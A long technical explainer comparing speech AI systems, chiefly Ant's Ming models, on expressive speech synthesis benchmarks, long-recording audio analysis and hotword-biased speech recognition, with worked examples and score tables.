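| VoxCPM2 | VoTSpeech | 84.7 | 71.8 | 56.8 |
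| VoTSpeech's baseline, with the instruction as ordinary text | VoTSpeech | 85.3 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| VoTSpeech | VoTSpeech | 84.8 | 78.5 | 66.9 |
| Ming-omni-tts-16.8B-A3B | JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 84.6 | 70.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B, voice design version | JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 85.9 | 81.1 | 62.9 |
| VoxCPM2 | JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 87.2 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| FireRedTTS3-Instruct | JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 69.7 |
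| JoyAI-Voice 2.0, voice design version | JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 90.1 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| Ming-3.0-tts-0.5B and tts-tiny | none found | none found | none found | none found |

Both Ming models score within six points of the best system when the instruction specifies the acoustics, but they trail the leaders by about 13 points in role play. They seem to be much better at following technical specifications than at inferring how a character would speak.

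inclusionAI describes Ming-omni-tts as on par with Qwen3-TTS in the Chinese part of this benchmark. In the VoTSpeech comparison, that is roughly right, since the small Ming model is behind by between one and four points. In the JD.com comparison, the much larger Ming model is behind by ten points in descriptive style and seven in role play.

The disagreement comes mostly from the Qwen3-TTS scores, which differ between the two papers by 5.1 points in descriptive style and 7.7 in role play. Both teams tested the same version of the model and named the same judge. They may have used different settings, and a model that starts from random noise produces different clips each time. JD.com's team also ran its own Qwen3-TTS tests but copied the Ming scores from the FireRedTTS3 report, which used the same replacement judge. A difference of a few points between papers therefore means very little.

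The comparison between VoTSpeech and its baseline is more reliable, because both started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same 1,544 hours of Chinese speech. Generating the voice first added 3.5 points on descriptive style and 2.6 on role play, but made no real difference on acoustic parameters.

But the baseline was already nine points ahead of Qwen3-TTS in role play, so most of VoTSpeech's lead there comes from its pretrained model or its training data. The role-play score also depends on where the voice latent goes. When the researchers gave the latent only to the network that produces the sound, and not to the backbone, the score fell to 63.9, slightly below the baseline.

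Yang and colleagues also asked 24 people to rate ten clips from each system. On a five-point scale for how well the speech followed the instruction, Ming-omni-tts-0.5B averaged 3.75, the baseline 3.96, Qwen3-TTS 4.06 and VoTSpeech 4.26. The margins of error are about ±0.2 points, so the order of systems with adjacent scores is uncertain. Ming did best on pronunciation, though, with the lowest character error rate of the six systems, 2.48%.

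Ming-omni-tts was particularly weak at emotion, even in Ant's own tests. inclusionAI reports 93% accuracy for requests to speak Cantonese but only 46.7% for requests for an emotion, although it says the model outperformed CosyVoice 3.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Several teams have compared Gemini's judgments with human ones. For a separate test of voice design, *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched those of nine audio researchers on 79.9% of individual attributes, such as whether a voice sounded old, but agreement on the overall verdict for a clip was only 56.1%.

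*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a speech model that Alibaba released in July, reports similar figures for the same judge. It agreed with people on 70.0% of simple instructions and 56.7% of the individual criteria in complex ones.

These figures look poor, but people also disagree with one another about whether a voice sounds "weary" or "aloof". Xiang's team reviewed the disputed criteria and found both answers defensible in 35.4% of cases. Gemini's mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On complex instructions, people's scores averaged 1.46 out of 3 and Gemini's averaged 1.48. Gemini is therefore much more useful for comparing averages over hundreds of clips than for judging a single clip.

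Training data could also distort the scores. *EMILIA2* used training instructions in the same three formats as InstructTTSEval, and its model averaged 76.2% on the benchmark in Chinese, close to Qwen3-TTS's 77.1%. Training on these formats may have raised its score, and a producer's own notes might look quite different.

### MINT-Bench and the German problem

*MINT-Bench*, from April 2026, covers ten languages and sorts its instructions into three groups. Easy instructions ask for one or two attributes, such as a child's voice or fast, excited speech. Hard ones combine at least three attributes, change the delivery partway through, hide one emotion beneath another or describe a character. The third group asks for stammering, breathlessness, coughs and other sounds outside ordinary speech. There are 890 items each in Chinese and English, and 274 in each of the other languages.

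The scoring has three stages. First, a speech recogniser checks the words. A clip passes if its error rate is below a threshold for that language, which is 2.35% for Chinese and 17.57% for German. Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rates how well the clip follows the instruction, from 1 to 3. Clips with a 3 can then earn one extra point for naturalness and one for expressiveness. The final score is:

score = share of clips that pass the word check × average rating, including extra points

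If 80% of a model's clips pass and the average rating is 2.5, its score is 2.0 out of 5. The word check doesn't apply to accents or to sounds such as coughs, because they can confuse the recogniser.

| System | English | Chinese | German | Chinese, delivery that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-omni-tts-0.5B | 1.70 | 2.56 | 0.26 | 2.07 |
| Ming-omni-tts-16.8B-A3B | 1.79 | 2.68 | 1.39 | 2.44 |
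| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B, voice design version | 2.94 | 3.12 | 3.57 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.66 | 2.95 | 3.96 | 2.86 |

The last column is the closest available test of director mode. It includes instructions such as starting quietly and thoughtfully, then becoming fast, loud and angry. Every system in the table does worse on it than on the Chinese test as a whole. The larger Ming model does better than Qwen3-TTS, although the column covers only 36 items.

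The small Ming model fails almost completely in German, with a word error rate of 53.4%. Its score for following instructions was 0.25. That score is the average rating, which is at least 1, multiplied by the share of clips that pass the word check, so at most a quarter of its German clips can have passed.

The instructions for German speech are in English and begin with a request to speak German, so the model has to handle two languages at once. That may have contributed to the failure, but Qwen3-TTS got only 2.8% of words wrong with the same setup.

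In Chinese, the small Ming model had the lowest error rate of any system tested, 0.6%, but it scored well below Qwen3-TTS overall, so clear pronunciation evidently doesn't ensure a good vocal performance.

Google makes both the judge and the highest-scoring system in English, so the judge could favour Gemini's speech. Somewhat reassuringly, the judge's scores correlated with the average human score almost as strongly as individual listeners' scores correlated with each other (0.75 versus 0.77 in English, and 0.67 versus 0.69 in Chinese).

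### A crowd with too few voices

All these tests measure whether a clip matches its instruction, so a system that used the same voice for every request for "a female voice" could get a perfect score. Such a system would be a nuisance for a game studio that needs twenty female characters. It could also harm a speech recogniser trained on its output, because the training data would contain too few kinds of speaker.

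Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Controllability*, a study from November, measured this variety in seven open speech models. None of them was from Ant, and all the tests were in English. The researchers gave each model the same neutral instruction with 30,000 different sentences, and compared the resulting voices with real recordings of those sentences. Their main measure was the Vendi score:

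Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

To calculate it, a program converts each clip into a speaker embedding and makes a table of the similarities between all pairs. The λ values are the eigenvalues of that table divided by the number of clips. The score is roughly the number of different voices in the set. Four clips of one voice would score 1. Two clips each of two completely different voices would give λ values of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and a score of 2.

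Every model's voices were less varied than those in the real recordings. For three models, the researchers adjusted the settings that control randomness or how closely the output follows the instruction, but none matched the variety of real speech at any setting they tried.

Variety also depended on the kind of voice requested. In five of the seven models, female voices were less varied than male ones. Qwen3-TTS scored 16.6 for female voices and 28.1 for male voices, and the gap was larger for children, with 6.5 for girls and 25.2 for boys. A test of instruction following would not have detected this difference, because the model reliably produced the requested gender.

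Varied voices may still not match the request. When Lin and colleagues asked for different accents, the voices remained about as varied as before but often had the wrong accent. North American English was the only accent that all seven models produced reliably. Requests for angry, happy or sad speech often produced a neutral voice.

For Ant's models, the only related figures found are in *MINT-Bench*, which includes a simpler measure of variety:

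diversity = (1 − average similarity between successful clips) × share of clips that succeed

Ming-omni-tts-0.5B scored 0.23 in Chinese and 0.35 in English, compared with 0.28 and 0.37 for Qwen3-TTS and 0.39 and 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low score can mean that the voices were too similar or that many clips didn't match the instruction, so these figures don't show which problem Ming has. They also include no comparison with real speech.

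### Written direction and inline tags

Some developers also let users put short commands inside the text. With invented tag names, the line about the letter might look like this:

`[gasp] You kept the letter. [pause] [tender] All these years, you kept it.`

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS accepts free-form written instructions and has 86 new tags that work on phrases or single words. According to Xiang and colleagues, the tags cover changes of expression as well as laughter, breathing, coughs and sighs. ByteDance launched Seed TTS 3.0 on 1 December with more than 80 tags in square brackets. IT之家's examples include sobbing, whispering, shouting, changes of pitch and emotions such as urgency or tenderness. ByteDance offers the model through an API at $20 per million characters.

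The advantage of a tag is that it sits in the text exactly where it applies. A written direction has to describe the place in words ("stress the first 'kept'"), and the model then has to find it. Tags are also easy to reuse, and an editing program can check their spelling before anyone pays for the audio.

Written direction can express things no tag covers, such as "she has rehearsed this sentence for years but can't get through it". It also suits gradual changes better, like the softening across the whole line in the example, because a tag marks a single point. For a long script, it would probably work best to combine a sentence of direction for the scene with a few tags where the timing matters.

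Models can learn tags from transcripts that contain them. *EMILIA2* used a speech recogniser that writes laughter, coughs and sighs into the transcript where they occur, and obtained 933,000 tagged examples. This works for sounds that a recogniser can detect, but a tag such as "tender" needs another source of labels.

There is little evidence on which approach works better. Xiang and colleagues tested complex instructions written in ordinary sentences and in a structured format with named fields. In Chinese, their model scored 72.0% with sentences and 65.3% with fields. In English, it scored 76.0% with sentences and 78.0% with fields. Neither format is the same as a tag inside the text, and the paper doesn't test the 86 tags separately. IT之家's article on Seed TTS 3.0 contains no test scores.

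The reports on Ming-3.0 describe director mode as written explanation and don't mention tags. Its predecessor, Ming-omni-tts-0.5B, produced non-verbal sounds poorly with either method. In *MINT-Bench*'s Chinese tests of coughs, breaths and similar sounds, it scored 1.68 out of 5 when the sounds were requested with tags in the text and 1.13 when they were requested with written instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.53 and 3.62. A producer whose script depends on a sob at a particular moment should try that line in Ming-3.0 before using it for a whole book.

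## Analysing long recordings without a transcript

Ming-3.0-audio-flash and Ming-3.0-audio-tiny process the audio of a long recording directly, to keep the tone, speakers and background noise that a transcript loses. IT之家 reports that they can transcribe and summarise recordings, analyse the opinions people express, and return structured output (data in fixed fields that another program can read).

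Searches found no design details, maximum recording length or test scores for either model. This section therefore describes the architecture of Ming-Flash-Omni, an earlier Ant model, and gives test results for other companies' models.

### One meeting, two methods

Suppose a kettle maker records an hour-long planning meeting. In minute 12, an engineer named Wei says, "We can ship fifteen in March." In minute 31, his colleague Ana says, "Great, another delay," in a flat, annoyed voice, and a door slams as somebody walks out.

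A basic cascade might process the recording like this:

1. A voice-activity detector picks out the stretches that contain speech. The slam isn't speech, so it goes no further.
2. A speech recogniser writes down the words. It puts "fifty" instead of "fifteen". It gets Ana's words right, but records neither her name nor her tone.
3. A language model reads the transcript and writes a summary: "The company will ship fifty kettles in March. The team welcomed the delay."

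The wrong number came from the recogniser. "Fifty" made sense in the sentence, and the language model had no recording to check it against. The mistake about the delay occurred even though the transcript of Ana's remark was correct. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026), a paper on recognising emotion in speech, has a similar example. A speaker says "Well done—now we're both trapped" angrily, and a system that relies mainly on the words classifies it as happy.

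Cleaning up a transcript can create new errors. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting software, used a language model to correct the spelling of technical terms, with instructions not to paraphrase or summarise. When the transcript was poor, the model condensed it anyway. The next model then received the shortened transcript with no sign that anything was missing.

A direct audio language model would process the kettle meeting differently:

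1. An audio encoder converts the whole recording, including Ana's tone and the slam, into a sequence of audio tokens. Here these are lists of numbers, each representing a short slice of sound.
2. A projection layer converts the audio tokens into the form that the backbone uses for text.
3. The backbone reads them together with the user's request and writes the answer.

With structured output, the answer could include a record like this one (the field names are invented):

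`{"time": "31:04", "speaker": "Ana", "words": "Great, another delay.", "tone": "annoyed", "background": "door slams"}`

A direct model can still get a word like "fifteen" wrong. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example in which a direct model and a cascade both turned "mountie" into "Amante". The error removed the clue that the question was about Canada, so both answered New York instead of Toronto.

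Models can also get the format of structured output wrong. *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding* (2026) reports that some speech models departed from the required format even on simple tasks such as transcription. A person might not mind, but a program expecting a "speaker" field could reject the whole record.

### What a better cascade can recover

Most companies would want more than this basic cascade. Engineers can add diarization, which works out who spoke when. A separate program divides the recording into turns, computes a voiceprint for each and groups the turns that sound like the same person.

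*An Omnilingual-ASR-Based Speech-LLM System for the 2nd MLC-SLM Challenge* (2026) shows how much this can help. The developers tested their system on 150 conversations, using an error rate that takes account of who said each word. The first version switched between speaker 1 and speaker 2 whenever the recogniser marked a new turn, and its error rate was 141.2%. Using separate programs to divide the speech into turns and group them by speaker cut the rate to 35.3%, and further changes cut it to 29.3%. That is still high, even though the developers had told the system that there were exactly two speakers.

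Alibaba Cloud also sells a recognition service that adds emotion tags. It detects seven states, including anger, sadness and calm, and one of its models accepts files of up to 12 hours. An "anger" tag next to Ana's remark would probably stop the language model from reporting that she was pleased. The tag wouldn't record which word she stressed, and catching the slam would require another detector.

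The cascade's biggest practical advantage is that people can check its transcript. If Wei doubts the figure of fifty, he can find the line, play minute 12, correct the number and run the summary again. A direct model can also write a transcript, but its summary doesn't have to be based on it, so correcting the transcript may not correct the summary. An insurer that has to justify a claim decision would have good reason to keep a transcript with either system.

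The direct method has an advantage when speakers use strong dialects. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test covering more than 100 languages and dialects, found that speech recognisers often remove tone, stress and regional features when they convert dialect into standard writing. Some of those features affect the meaning, and a language model can't restore them from the text.

### How Ming-Flash-Omni takes in sound

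Ant's earlier model, version 2.0, has the three parts of a direct system. The sample code in inclusionAI's model card selects an encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and loads a separate audio projection layer. *Ming-Flash-Omni* identifies the backbone as Ling-Flash-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 6.1 billion of them active for each token.

A small network called a router scores the sub-networks, or experts, for each token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring ones:

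output = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here x is the token's current list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. Running so few of the parameters reduces the computation for a long recording, but storing all of them takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Ant Ling's *Ming-flash-omni-Preview*, a post on an earlier version, describes routing by modality. The choice of experts depends partly on whether a token represents text, an image or sound, so audio and text tokens can be routed differently. The post gives slightly different sizes, 103 billion parameters with 9 billion active, possibly because Ant counted different parts of the system.

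Ant trained Ming-Flash-Omni in stages on increasingly long sequences, up to 64,000 tokens. It also trained the model to use surrounding text when recognising speech, which is closer to what Ming-3.0-asr-tiny does. Audio-flash may have inherited some or all of this design, but the word "flash" in both names is weak evidence of that.

### An hour in tokens

Assume that a model uses 12.5 audio tokens for each second of sound. An hour then takes:

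12.5 × 3,600 = 45,000 audio tokens

The rate is only an illustration, because none of the Ming-3.0 documents found confirms it. Ming-Flash-Omni uses 12.5 frames a second to produce speech, not to process it as input. Some models do use this rate for input. For example, 千问云, a cloud platform offering Alibaba's Qwen models, counts 12.5 tokens a second for a model that describes recordings. That model accepts at most 32,768 tokens, so the kettle meeting would exceed that limit after about 44 minutes.

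A transcript of the same hour is much shorter. At 150 words a minute, the meeting contains 9,000 words. If each word takes an average of one and a third text tokens, that makes 12,000 tokens, a little over a quarter as many as the audio version.

The difference in computing can be larger than the difference in length. In standard attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, each token is compared with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length:

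(45,000 / 12,000)² ≈ 14

The audio version therefore needs about 14 times as many comparisons. The difference in total computation is smaller, because computation in other parts of the model grows only in proportion to length and the cascade also has to run a recogniser. But other models use more tokens. In *AudioMarathon* (2025), a test with recordings of up to five minutes, 300 seconds of sound took 7,500 tokens, or 25 a second. At that rate, an hour takes 90,000 tokens and about 56 times as many comparisons as the transcript. This is presumably why 凤凰网 mentions fast processing of long sequences as a requirement for Ant's method.

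When a recording exceeded a downloadable model's limit, *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a multilingual test of long recordings, gave the model the longest opening section it could accept. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni this was 40 minutes, so if a meeting's participants had changed their minds in minute 55, the model would not have received that part.

### Whether models use tone

Receiving the sound doesn't guarantee that a model uses more than the words. Billa describes the possible benefit with a formula:

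acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With an accurate transcript, the surplus is close to zero for "How many kettles will ship in March?" and much larger for "Was Ana pleased?"

Billa compared four direct models with cascades built on Whisper. Each of the three downloadable models had a matching cascade that used the same language model, to separate the effect of direct audio input from that of a better language model. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade on news stories. When both misclassified a story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time.

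The direct models mostly did no better than a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B at recognising emotions and sarcasm in television dialogue, although they should have had an advantage. On 2,610 lines from *Friends*, sorted into seven emotions, the cascade was right 51.8% of the time. The downloadable direct models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. On sarcasm, only Gemini clearly beat the cascade, scoring 68.1% against 60.0%.

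Background noise also hurt the direct models more. On clean recordings, Gemini was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, it was 5.6 points behind.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested whether models could recognise emotion when the words were neutral, matched the tone or conflicted with it, and found that they still relied more on words than on tone. When they had to judge from the sound alone, they scored only about 25–35%. Both studies used old models, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones.

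The Whisper encoder that Ant chose may preserve words better than tone, because OpenAI trained Whisper mainly to transcribe and translate. Ant's own speech tokenizer, MingTok-Audio, isn't clearly better. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), it belonged to the only group of systems that did not perform well on three standard emotion tests.

### The same meetings as sound and as text

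Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the kettle example in *Don't Just Listen, Try Planning*. They gave three audio language models either recordings of whole meetings or the transcripts, then asked the same questions. A language model wrote the questions and people checked them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 28 Mandarin meetings averaging 32 minutes. "Sound" questions are about, for instance, who seemed most agitated or why somebody suddenly spoke loudly.

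| Model | Input | Facts | Inference | Timing | Summary | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Audio | 29.3 | 27.3 | 15.8 | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Transcript | 47.7 | 63.5 | 38.3 | 32.7 | 11.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio | 35.7 | 35.2 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 32.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Transcript | 32.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 21.1 | 9.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | Audio | 54.5 | 54.5 | 16.9 | 39.9 | 25.2 |
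| MiMo-Audio | Transcript | 48.0 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Tang and colleagues' system | Both | 57.3 | 66.5 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 39.9 |

All three models did better on sound questions when given the audio, and on inference and timing questions when given the transcript. But on a second set of 34 English meetings, only Audio Flamingo 3 clearly benefited from audio on the sound questions. The other two did slightly better with the transcript, although all the scores were below 18%.

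The best results came from a cascade in which Tang and colleagues transcribed the meetings, labelled the speakers and linked related remarks. A language model could then search these links and return to the original audio when necessary. Removing access to the audio cut the score on questions about sound in the English meetings from 35.7% to 12.1%. The system did well even though about one in five words in its transcripts was wrong, but the repeated searching makes it slower than a single pass.

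### Accuracy over an hour or more

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio models on 360 recordings in English and Chinese, divided into three groups averaging 16, 42 and 90 minutes. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for some of the models and for GPT-5.4, which received only text.

| System | Input | 16 minutes | 42 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Audio | 79.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
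| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Audio | 76.7% | 74.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | Audio, up to 80 minutes | 56.9% | 57.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Transcript | 64.8% | 60.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Detailed description of the recording | 83.2% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Question only | 41.1% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Ming-3.0-audio-flash and audio-tiny | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The researchers removed questions that a language model could answer from the words alone, so the transcript results look worse than they would in ordinary use. Even so, length is evidently a problem for written input too, since GPT-5.4's accuracy with transcripts fell by about 11 points between the shortest and longest groups, roughly as much as Gemini's with audio.

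The audio models were particularly weak at counting events and finding when they happened. Huang and colleagues found that the leading models kept only about half their accuracy on timing questions when the answer options were removed. A model might pick "minute 31" from four options but be unable to give the time without them. Anyone who needs reliable timestamps in meeting minutes should therefore test for them separately.

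Transcription of long recordings can fail much more severely. In *ChronosAudio* (2026), the closed models' transcription score fell from 42.66 on short recordings to 3.86 on long ones, although its recordings averaged only about six minutes.

*VoiceGiraffe* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct input with a richer cascade. The test used 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 123 recordings, which averaged 55 minutes and included podcasts, sports commentary and television dramas. In the cascade, an audio model described each 30-second piece, including the words, the speaker's apparent age and emotion, other sounds and music. Either the same model or a separate language model then used all the descriptions to answer the questions.

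| Audio model | Whole recording | Its own descriptions | Its descriptions, read by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 64.5% | 57.9% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Not tested | 3.7% | 76.5% |

People scored 70.5%. Direct input worked well for the Qwen models when each model worked alone, but the highest score came from a cascade. MiniCPM-o, a downloadable model with 9 billion parameters, scored 3.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it presumably failed to give usable answers to such long inputs. However, Gemini scored 76.5% using MiniCPM-o's descriptions. A company could therefore run a small audio model on its own computers and leave the reasoning to a stronger text model, if it was willing to send out the descriptions.

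On questions about emotion, age, pitch and other features of the voice, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 72.0% when given the whole recording and 69.4% when given its own descriptions instead. People scored 79.2%. Direct input gave only a small advantage here, perhaps because the descriptions already contained much of the relevant information.

Alibaba researchers produced both *LongAudioSpan* and *VoiceGiraffe*, and an Alibaba model had the highest direct-input score in each. Ye and colleagues also used Alibaba's Qwen models to describe the recordings when building their questions, which may have favoured those models. It is harder to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, with direct input, scored 74.4% on *LongAudioSpan*'s 42-minute group but only 40.5% on *VoiceGiraffe*. The questions differed, and Huang and colleagues ran Gemini in its thinking mode while Ye's team did not. A single published score for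 audio-flash would leave similar doubts, so a prospective user would learn more by testing it on a few of their own meetings, both as audio and as transcripts.

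## Recognising speech with hotwords and context

Ming-3.0-asr-tiny only transcribes speech and leaves the analysis to an app or another model. According to IT之家, it relies on a language model's ability to use context, in this case hotwords and the preceding conversation.

Searches found no design details or test scores for it. The example here is instead Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, an open-weight recogniser from January 2026 that also builds on a language model and is much better documented.

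### From sound to transcript

*Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser with the same three parts as a direct audio language model. The encoder receives measurements of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands and shortens this sequence eightfold, to 12.5 frames a second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. A projector passes the frames to the backbone, which processes them together with any text in the prompt. The backbone outputs the name of the language, then the transcript, one token at a time.

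A four-second question takes 50 frames. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(transcript | audio, context) = Π P(tokenᵢ | audio, context, earlier tokens)

Hotwords and earlier dialogue are both context in this formula, and they can change which of two similar-sounding words is more probable.

The 1.7B version is named for the size of its backbone alone, and its encoder adds another 300 million parameters. Alibaba first trained the encoder on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made transcripts. Near the end of training, Alibaba taught the whole model to treat the prompt as background knowledge and ignore any instructions in it. Otherwise, a phrase like "summarise this" in the context could make the model do something other than transcribe.

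### A drug that sounds like two ordinary words

Lasix, a brand name for the diuretic furosemide, sounds the same as "lay six". If a patient asks a health app, "Can I take Lasix in the evening?", a recogniser trained on few examples of the name might write "Can I take lay six in the evening?"

Since the sound fits both versions equally well, the other evidence has to decide. A simple way to combine it is:

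odds of "Lasix" = odds from the rest of the sentence × boost from the context

The numbers in this table are invented. The hotword list multiplies the odds by 20, and an earlier mention of Lasix in the conversation multiplies them by another 3.

| Sentence | Context | Odds, "Lasix" to "lay six" | Chance of "Lasix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ... in the evening?" | None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| "Can I take ... in the evening?" | Hotword list | 5 to 1 | 83% |
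| "Can I take ... in the evening?" | Hotword list and earlier mention | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| "My hens ... eggs a week." | Hotword list | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| "My hens ... eggs a week." | Hotword list with a boost of 100,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

In the last row, the recogniser makes the opposite error and writes a listed word that nobody said, giving "My hens Lasix eggs a week." In a medical record, this kind of error could add a drug the patient has never taken. A real recogniser doesn't calculate these factors separately, but the same trade-off applies.

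Some services let customers adjust the boost. Alibaba Cloud's *Improve recognition accuracy*, a guide to the company's recognisers, recommends a weight of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. It suggests only 1 or 2 for a hotword that sounds like a common word, so Lasix would need the lower setting. A higher weight can make the recogniser transcribe the common word as the hotword.

According to the guide, earlier dialogue helps mainly through word matching, so it should contain the exact word that the speaker will use. A previous reply containing "Lasix" would help Alibaba's recognisers much more than one that mentioned only swollen ankles and water tablets. These services keep at most the five latest turns, with up to 400 characters each, so a drug named at the start of a long consultation may no longer be in the context when it comes up again.

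IT之家 doesn't specify how much dialogue asr-tiny accepts, or whether users can set weights for its hotwords.

### Choosing which hotwords to show the model

A hospital may have thousands of drug names, and a navigation app may have millions of places. Putting them all in the prompt would slow the recogniser down and give it more wrong words to choose from. Alibaba Cloud limits a list to 2,000 hotwords on its newer models. On its Qwen-Audio recognisers, if a customer's stored list and extra words together exceed that limit, the system picks 2,000 at random, so a drug name such as Lasix might be left out.

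Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NIM4-ASR*, present a more careful method from the carmaker NIO. Their recogniser, which has 2.3 billion parameters, chooses candidates separately for each utterance:

1. A small network converts the encoder's output into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.
2. A search program compares them with the stored pronunciation of every hotword and keeps only exact matches. This takes less than a millisecond, even with millions of entries.
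3. If one match lies inside a longer one, the program keeps the longer one, such as "NIO House" instead of "NIO".
4. The backbone receives the remaining names as hints and writes the transcript.

Xie and colleagues chose exact matching because they consider a wrong hint more harmful than a missing one. Without a hint, the language model may still produce the right name from its training, but a hint containing a similar, incorrect name can cause an error.

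Exact matching would keep "Losec", a stomach medicine, off the list when somebody says "Lasix". It wouldn't help in the hens example, where the search would still suggest the drug because "lay six" and "Lasix" have the same phonemes. The backbone has to use the meaning of the sentence to reject it. NIO trained for this by sometimes adding decoy names to the hints, which sounded the same or nearly the same as the correct name.

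The researchers tested the method on place names in two cities, with millions of names in each database. In the first city, the recogniser wrote 88.1% of names correctly with the hints, up from 82.6% without them, and the character error rate fell from 3.85% to 3.33%. In the second, correct names rose from 77.5% to 83.6%, and the error rate fell from 4.94% to 4.31%. The hints reduced missed names by almost a third in the first city and by a little over a quarter in the second.

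These gains are useful, but the test recordings were full of place names, so they don't show how often a hint would intrude on an ordinary sentence. The paper also doesn't compare exact matching with a looser search, so its case for exact matching rests mostly on the argument about wrong hints. A strong accent could also be a problem, since one different phoneme is enough to prevent a match. Xie and colleagues list better hotword support for accents and dialects as future work.

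Ant tried to limit the opposite error in its earlier model, Ming-Flash-Omni, through its training data. According to *Ming-Flash-Omni*, a language model helped create 3 million Chinese and English examples, each with a recording, a transcript, a passage of context and a list of names. Ant then removed some of the keywords and added negative examples to teach the model to discriminate. Ant may have used similar data for asr-tiny. The reports call the hotwords "candidates", which suggests that the list can include words nobody says, but they don't explain how Ant selects the hotwords.

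### ContextASR-Bench

Ordinary error rates give every word the same weight, so *ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) scores names separately. The test has about 40,000 recordings in Mandarin and English, with more than 300,000 names and technical terms.

The recordings are synthetic. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the texts, some on subjects such as medicine and others as conversations about films. Speech synthesisers read them aloud in voices copied from 20,000 reference clips. The researchers used speech recognisers to check the pronunciation and discarded recordings with too many wrong phonemes. This method gives the researchers precise control over the words, but the sound is much cleaner than a phone call from a busy clinic.

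Each model can take the test with no context, with a broad hint such as the subject or film title, or with a list of the names in the recording. There are three measures:

- The word error rate covers the whole transcript.
- The name error rate covers only names, including near matches.
- The missed-name rate is 1 − (names written exactly right / names spoken).

Whisper-large-v3 shows why the separate measures matter. On the English subject recordings it got 9.4% of words wrong but missed 39.9% of names.

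Broad hints helped little. On the same recordings, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B missed 21.3% of names without context, 21.1% when given the subject and 8.7% when given the list. A film title helped more than a subject label. In the Mandarin film conversations, it cut the share of missed names from 34.5% to 29.8%, while the full list cut it to 13.2%. This fits Alibaba Cloud's advice to include the exact words.

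The list also caused an extreme form of the opposite error, in which some models stopped transcribing and just repeated the names in the prompt. In the English subject recordings, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 missed fewer names than Kimi-Audio (6.5% compared with 8.0%) but got more of all words wrong (8.2% compared with 2.9%), so comparing only the missed-name rates would favour the worse recogniser.

Even the test with a list is easier than real use, because every listed name occurs in the recording. A doctor's hotword list would mostly contain drugs that a given patient never mentions.

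### Ming-Flash-Omni's scores

Ant reports an average of 3.30 for Ming-Flash-Omni on ContextASR-Bench, the best in its comparison. Ant doesn't say which context setting it used, but its scores for Kimi-Audio and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 are identical to those Wang and colleagues obtained with the list of names. The published average combines three different measures, so this table shows them separately. Each figure is the mean over the test's four parts, calculated from Ant's scores.

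| Model | Word error rate | Name error rate | Missed names | Ant's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-Flash-Omni | 2.33% | 5.96% | 1.60% | 3.30 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.04% | 7.32% | 3.33% | 4.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.98% | 10.42% | 0.62% | 4.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91% | 9.58% | 4.42% | 6.30 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.11% | 11.81% | 12.82% | 9.24 |
| Ming-3.0-asr-tiny | None found | None found | None found | None found |

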